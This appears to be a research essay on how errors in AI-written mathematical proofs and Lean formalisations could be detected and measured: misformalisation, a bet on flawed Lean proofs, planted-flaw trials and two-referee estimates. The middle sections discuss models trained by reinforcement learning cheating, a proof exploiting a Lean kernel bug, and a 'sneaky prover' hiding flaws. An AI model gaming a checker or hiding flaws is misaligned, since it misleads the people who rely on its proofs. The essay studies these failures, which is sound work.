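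In mathematics, how much people must read to check a formal statement depends mainly on the definitions it uses. The definition of perfectoid spaces in Lean relies on more than 3,000 others. Many of those are also used in other theorems, so mathematicians can check them once and reuse them. A new theorem about prime numbers may add no definitions to check, while a theorem about several newly invented objects adds one for each object, plus any unfamiliar definitions those rely on.

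Definitions that appear only inside the proof do not have to mean what their names suggest. Fermat's last theorem is a statement about whole numbers and powers, so a wrong definition of a more advanced object in Claude's 13 million lines could not make the theorem false. It could still mislead anyone who reused it in their own statements. Bastounis and colleagues have a similar worry about Mathlib, where one mistranslated statement could undermine the results that build on it.

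### Who can read it

Reading a formal statement takes knowledge of both the mathematics and Lean, and few people have both. A specialist in the mathematics may not know what `sInf` returns for an empty set, and a Lean expert may not know that the interesting version of Navier–Stokes has no outside force. Even the five physicists on the Yang–Mills committee needed about two weeks to check OpenAI's formal version.

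The people who most want a certificate may be the least able to interpret it. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, observed that hobbyists had begun using Lean to show that their proofs were correct. Professional mathematicians were also using it for work outside their expertise, and found that AI could often convert their proofs into Lean even if they did not know the language well. These users may have nobody at hand who can tell them what a proof that compiles has proved.

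Learning to read formal statements may also be harder than it sounds. Donaldson says that, in his experience, specifying what a program should do is challenging, contrary to an older claim that it needs only straightforward mathematics. A language model can explain a formal statement in English, but its explanation may contain the same misunderstanding as the translation.

Tests can make a definition easier to check. If the definition is right, familiar examples should satisfy it and familiar non-examples should not, and an author can prove both in Lean. A specialist then needs to understand only what each test states. For the misformalised n₀, a single test that required one member of the set would have exposed the mistake. The Yang–Mills committee also used its own tests. For a newly invented object, though, perhaps only a few specialists will know which examples to test.

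## How the forecast could be scored

Errors that nobody notices go unrecorded. If mathematicians report few errors in AI-written proofs over the next five years, optimists and pessimists could still disagree about whether there were few to find or readers missed them.

Readers have also had less time to find flaws in newer proofs. Suppose 1,000 proofs from 2026 and 1,000 from 2030 each contain 50 flaws that referees missed, and that every year readers find a fifth of those that remain. By 2031 they will have found about 34 of the flaws in the older proofs but only 10 in the newer ones. The model that wrote the newer proofs would look more than three times as reliable, although the two sets had the same number of flaws.

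Older proofs have had more time for errors to be found. Comparing proofs at the same age, for example by counting errors found within a year of release, would correct for this, but not for differences in how closely people read them. If hardly anyone can follow a proof, a lack of reported errors is weak evidence that it is correct. Two weeks after OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof, James Maynard told NPR that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from it.

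### A $256 bet on Lean

In September 2026 two specialists in formal methods, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether a flawed Lean proof would fool experienced users for two days. Max wins if all of these things happen within a year:

- Someone posts or publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that is flawed, either because it subtly misstates the theorem or because it exploits a weakness in Lean.
- The proof passes Comparator, a tool that compares a submitted proof with a separate, trusted statement of the theorem.
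- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining the proof and discussing it on the Lean community's chat forum.
- It still takes at least 48 hours for anyone to discover the flaw.

The loser will pay a charity of the winner's choice. Passing Comparator is a demanding condition, since Lean's release notes (2026) recommend the tool for checking proofs that may be dishonest.

Max expects AI companies to spend heavily on training models to write Lean, because a program can score every attempt. He thinks reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat, and that it would be silly to assume Lean will be an exception. He is less sure that the cheating will get past a quick expert review, but he thinks it will because models are improving so fast. He has worked with formal methods for about eight years but does not call himself a Lean expert.

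Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms for the Mathlib Initiative, agrees with much of this. He expects people to find more soundness bugs and some models to exploit them, but he doubts that such a proof would survive two days of scrutiny. Lean lets users inspect a proof at many stages, and a trick that works at one stage is usually visible at another. Code that interferes with Lean also tends to look odd. If specialists suspect the kernel, they can export the finished proof as plain data and study it without running any of the author's code.

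He worries most about a small trick hidden in an enormous proof, and admits he has given little thought to misformalisation. Misformalisation seems the likelier way for him to lose, since even the Yang–Mills committee needed far more than 48 hours to check OpenAI's formal version.

Believable but wrong Lean proofs used to be uncommon. In December 2025 Rute wrote that many AI-written proofs did not compile, and that AI systems had rarely exploited quirks of Lean to make a bad proof look good. The best-known case since then concerns the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd.

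On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" that exploited a bug in the kernel. Nanoda, an independent kernel, also missed the error, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug, and Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

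People who reviewed Kumar's code could tell that it was cheating, but the small example that isolated the bug came three days after publication. In a similar case, Max and Thomas could disagree about who won, because their terms don't specify whether the 48-hour limit applies to seeing that the proof is wrong or to finding out why.

The bet mainly tests the claim that formal checking does not make up for what human readers lose. It also tests whether specialists miss flaws, but only in Lean and only for two days. If Max wins, he will have shown that such a failure can happen, though one case is weak evidence of how often it does. If Thomas wins, a flawed proof may still have passed every check and gone unnoticed past September 2027.

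### Other dated predictions

Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, has a question on whether an AI will be able to formalise at least 75% of the proofs posted to the arXiv's mathematics categories in 2029. A "yes" would strongly support the view that formal checking can keep up, provided that the formal statements matched the papers.

Daniel Litt set a different test in Manifold's *AI outperforms humans in all mathematical research areas by 2028?* (2025). On 17 July 2028, he will decide whether publicly available AI tools outperform most professional mathematicians, including him. For a "yes", the tools should be able to produce high-quality original research with very little human input. One snapshot of the market put the chance of a "yes" at 30%. Because the question is about ability, either answer would be compatible with many undetected errors in AI-written proofs or with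 very few.

Manifold's question *Major blunder in a physics paper attributed to AI* is closer to the forecast's subject. People bet on whether *Nature* or *Science* would publish a physics paper whose main result then failed because of AI. The authors had to publicly blame their AI tools for the mistake by the end of 2025. These terms were clear, but they left out errors that nobody found and errors that authors preferred to explain in some other way. They also left little time to refute a paper published late in the year.

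Other questions allow more time for disputes to arise. Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* stays open long enough for this and requires most of the mathematical community to accept a proof. The closing date of Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* can move while a proof's validity remains uncertain. This question should resolve as "no", since Alpöge's proof came from Anthropic.

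Waiting longer to score the forecast helps when someone has objected to a proof, but a proof with a flaw that nobody suspects would still count as valid. To test the forecast, a question would have to name a set of accepted proofs and a date by which someone will have re-examined them.

### Planting flaws

Researchers can avoid the problem of unseen flaws by planting known ones. They could start with informal proofs that closely match a formal version, insert one flaw into half of the copies, and give all the copies to specialists who do not know which ones are flawed. The flawed copies would show how often the specialists miss a flaw, and the clean copies would show how often they raise false alarms.

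To compare model generations, researchers could have an older and a newer model each act like the sneaky prover that Kirchner and colleagues trained, hiding flaws in proofs of the same theorems. A referee should get credit only for identifying the planted flaw, since one who rejected every proof would otherwise get a perfect score. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that studies of AI oversight have mostly recorded whether judges reach the right verdict, and much less often whether they find the real error.

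The researchers' own collection covers mathematics, medicine, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. They made some of its flawed solutions by telling models to introduce errors, and people then reviewed and sometimes rewrote these solutions. Human experts did better than the best models of early 2025 on some tasks.

More recent experiments of this kind have tested AI reviewers. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models caught nearly all of his first set, so he made the errors subtler, partly by deleting important information. The best system, GPT-5.5, then caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. An omission can also invalidate a mathematical proof, as in the proof about circles that never showed that a shortest curve exists.

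In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to mathematics, planting 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning. They graded each error as subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle mathematical error might be a wrong sign on a minor term, and a blatant one might be a quantity with impossible units. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 missed about 24% of the mathematical errors in the astrophysics papers and 9% in the machine learning papers. Most systems raised false alarms less than 10% of the time, and mathematics was the main source.

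The result depended heavily on the model and the instructions. With one sentence of instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught only 2.4% of the mathematical errors in astrophysics, while GPT-5.5 caught 73.8%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's figure to 45.2%. An experiment with one checker and one prompt could therefore be very misleading about what AI checkers can do.

The main weakness of this approach is that planted flaws may not resemble real ones. *K2-Horizon* warns that inserting errors can produce esoteric or unnatural mistakes that would never arise in practice. Researchers could also use flaws that models made on their own, but only those that somebody had already found.

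A trial with human specialists would be expensive but affordable. It would need about 60 flawed proofs from each of two model generations to tell a miss rate of 10% from one of 30% fairly reliably. With an equal number of clean copies, the specialists would do 240 readings. At five hours and $500 each, the readings would cost $120,000, not much more than formalising the combinatorics textbook did.

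If specialists missed a much larger share of the flaws in the newer model's proofs than in the older model's, that would favour the view that human readers will become unable to find the errors, especially if AI checkers missed the same flaws. If the specialists' miss rate stayed low, or AI checkers caught most of what they missed, that would favour the view that errors will remain findable. Giving the same copies to non-specialists would show how much the two groups' miss rates differ. The researchers could also try to formalise the flawed copies, to see whether the system exposes each flaw or repairs it without flagging it.

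### Formalising accepted proofs

Scorers could also try to formalise proofs that specialists have accepted and count the ones that turn out to be flawed. Formalisation has already exposed errors in individual cases, such as Tao's 2023 paper.

Kevin Buzzard describes another case in *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*. He had two language models write an exposition from some classic papers on finite flat group schemes, which he needed for his work on Fermat's last theorem. The day before a workshop, he gave the exposition to Logos, whose tool writes Lean. On the workshop's first day, Logos told him that one of the claims was false and gave him an explicit counterexample.

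Neither case gives a rate. To get one, researchers would have to choose accepted proofs at random and report every outcome, including failed attempts. They would also have to compare the Lean code with the original text, since the translator may have changed the argument.

Translating a proof into Lean may change its argument, even when the original is correct. In an example from Bastounis and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra had to formalise a proof that, for a symmetric matrix (a table of numbers) A, the diagonal entries of A² never add up to less than zero. The written proof first changed coordinates to make A diagonal. The model skipped that step and showed directly that the total is a sum of squares. Both arguments are valid, but Lean checked only the model's.

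The table shows how the results might look for 100 accepted proofs. The figures are invented.

| Outcome | Proofs | Verdict on the informal proof |
|---|---|---|
| Lean version follows the text | 70 | Sound |
| Lean version uses a different argument | 10 | Undecided |
| Lean version needs a repair that a specialist would want to check | 6 | Flawed |
| Counterexample to a step or to the theorem | 2 | Flawed |
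| No formal proof within the budget | 12 | Undecided |

Specialists would have missed flaws in at least 8 of these proofs and possibly as many as 30. Better formalisation systems would narrow that range.

The 17 solutions that passed First Proof's June round would make a good first sample. Formalising them would cost at most about $41,000, at 12 pages each and the textbook's rate of $200 a page. Even if all 17 proved sound, the share of flawed proofs among such accepted solutions could still be as high as 16%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 proofs, all of them sound.

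If a large share of the proofs turned out to be flawed, that would show that specialists miss many errors. It would also support optimism about formal checking, because formalisation would have caught those errors. A very small share would support the view that better models keep errors rare. If most attempts at formalisation stalled, there would be much less reason to hope that formal checking can keep up with AI-written proofs.

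### Comparing two referees

With two independent referees, one can estimate how many flaws both missed. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, traces the method to the mathematician George Pólya, who proposed it in 1975 for misprints.

Suppose referee A finds 12 flaws in a batch of proofs, referee B finds 10, and 8 of these are the same. A found 8 of B's 10 flaws, which suggests that A finds about 80% of all flaws. If A's 12 flaws are 80% of the total, there are 15:

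12 × 10 / 8 = 15.

Between them, the referees found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different flaws, so the estimate is that they missed one.

With so few flaws, a small change in the overlap changes the estimate a lot. If the referees had only 6 flaws in common, the estimated total would be 20. They would have found 16 of those, so the estimated number of missed flaws would rise from one to four. Klazar proves a guarantee for the method, but it is very conservative. For referees as good as these two, it takes about 10,000 flaws to guarantee a 95% chance that the estimate is within 20% of the truth. The estimate will usually be more accurate than the guarantee implies, but researchers would still need to combine results from many proofs.

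The calculation also assumes that the referees work independently. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) defines this to mean that whether one person finds an item does not affect the other's chance of finding it. Each referee would therefore have to separately record the flaws they find before talking to the other. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), which compares this method with others, lists the counts the method needs: the defects found only by the first inspector, only by the second, and by both.

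The estimate will be too low if both referees find the same flaws difficult, even if they work in separate rooms. Suppose there are 10 easy flaws, which each referee has a 90% chance of finding, and 10 hard ones, which each has a 20% chance of finding. On average, each referee finds 11 flaws, and they have 8.5 in common, so the estimate is about 14 flaws instead of 20. The referees have missed 6 or 7 flaws, but by this estimate they have missed fewer than one. A flaw that neither referee could recognise would not affect the estimate.

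First Proof's June reports contain much of the data needed for the calculation, since two or three specialists read each solution. One could count flawed proofs instead of individual flaws. The referees agreed about which solutions were correct, so the estimated number of flawed proofs they missed would be close to zero. But that estimate could be too low, because the referees may have shared blind spots and did not work fully independently.

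Some studies of AI-written proofs do not allow even this rough estimate. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026), for example, relies on one person's audit of eight proofs and acknowledges that the audit could have systematic blind spots. A second reader would have made it possible to estimate what the first missed.

Shared blind spots make the estimate too low, so a high estimate is more informative than a low one. If specialists working separately kept finding different flaws, and the estimated number of missed flaws grew with each generation of models, that would be strong evidence that human readers are failing to keep up. An estimate near zero would be only weak evidence that experts can still find the errors. Researchers could measure some of the bias by planting flaws in the same proofs and checking whether the two referees miss the same ones more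 often than chance predicts.
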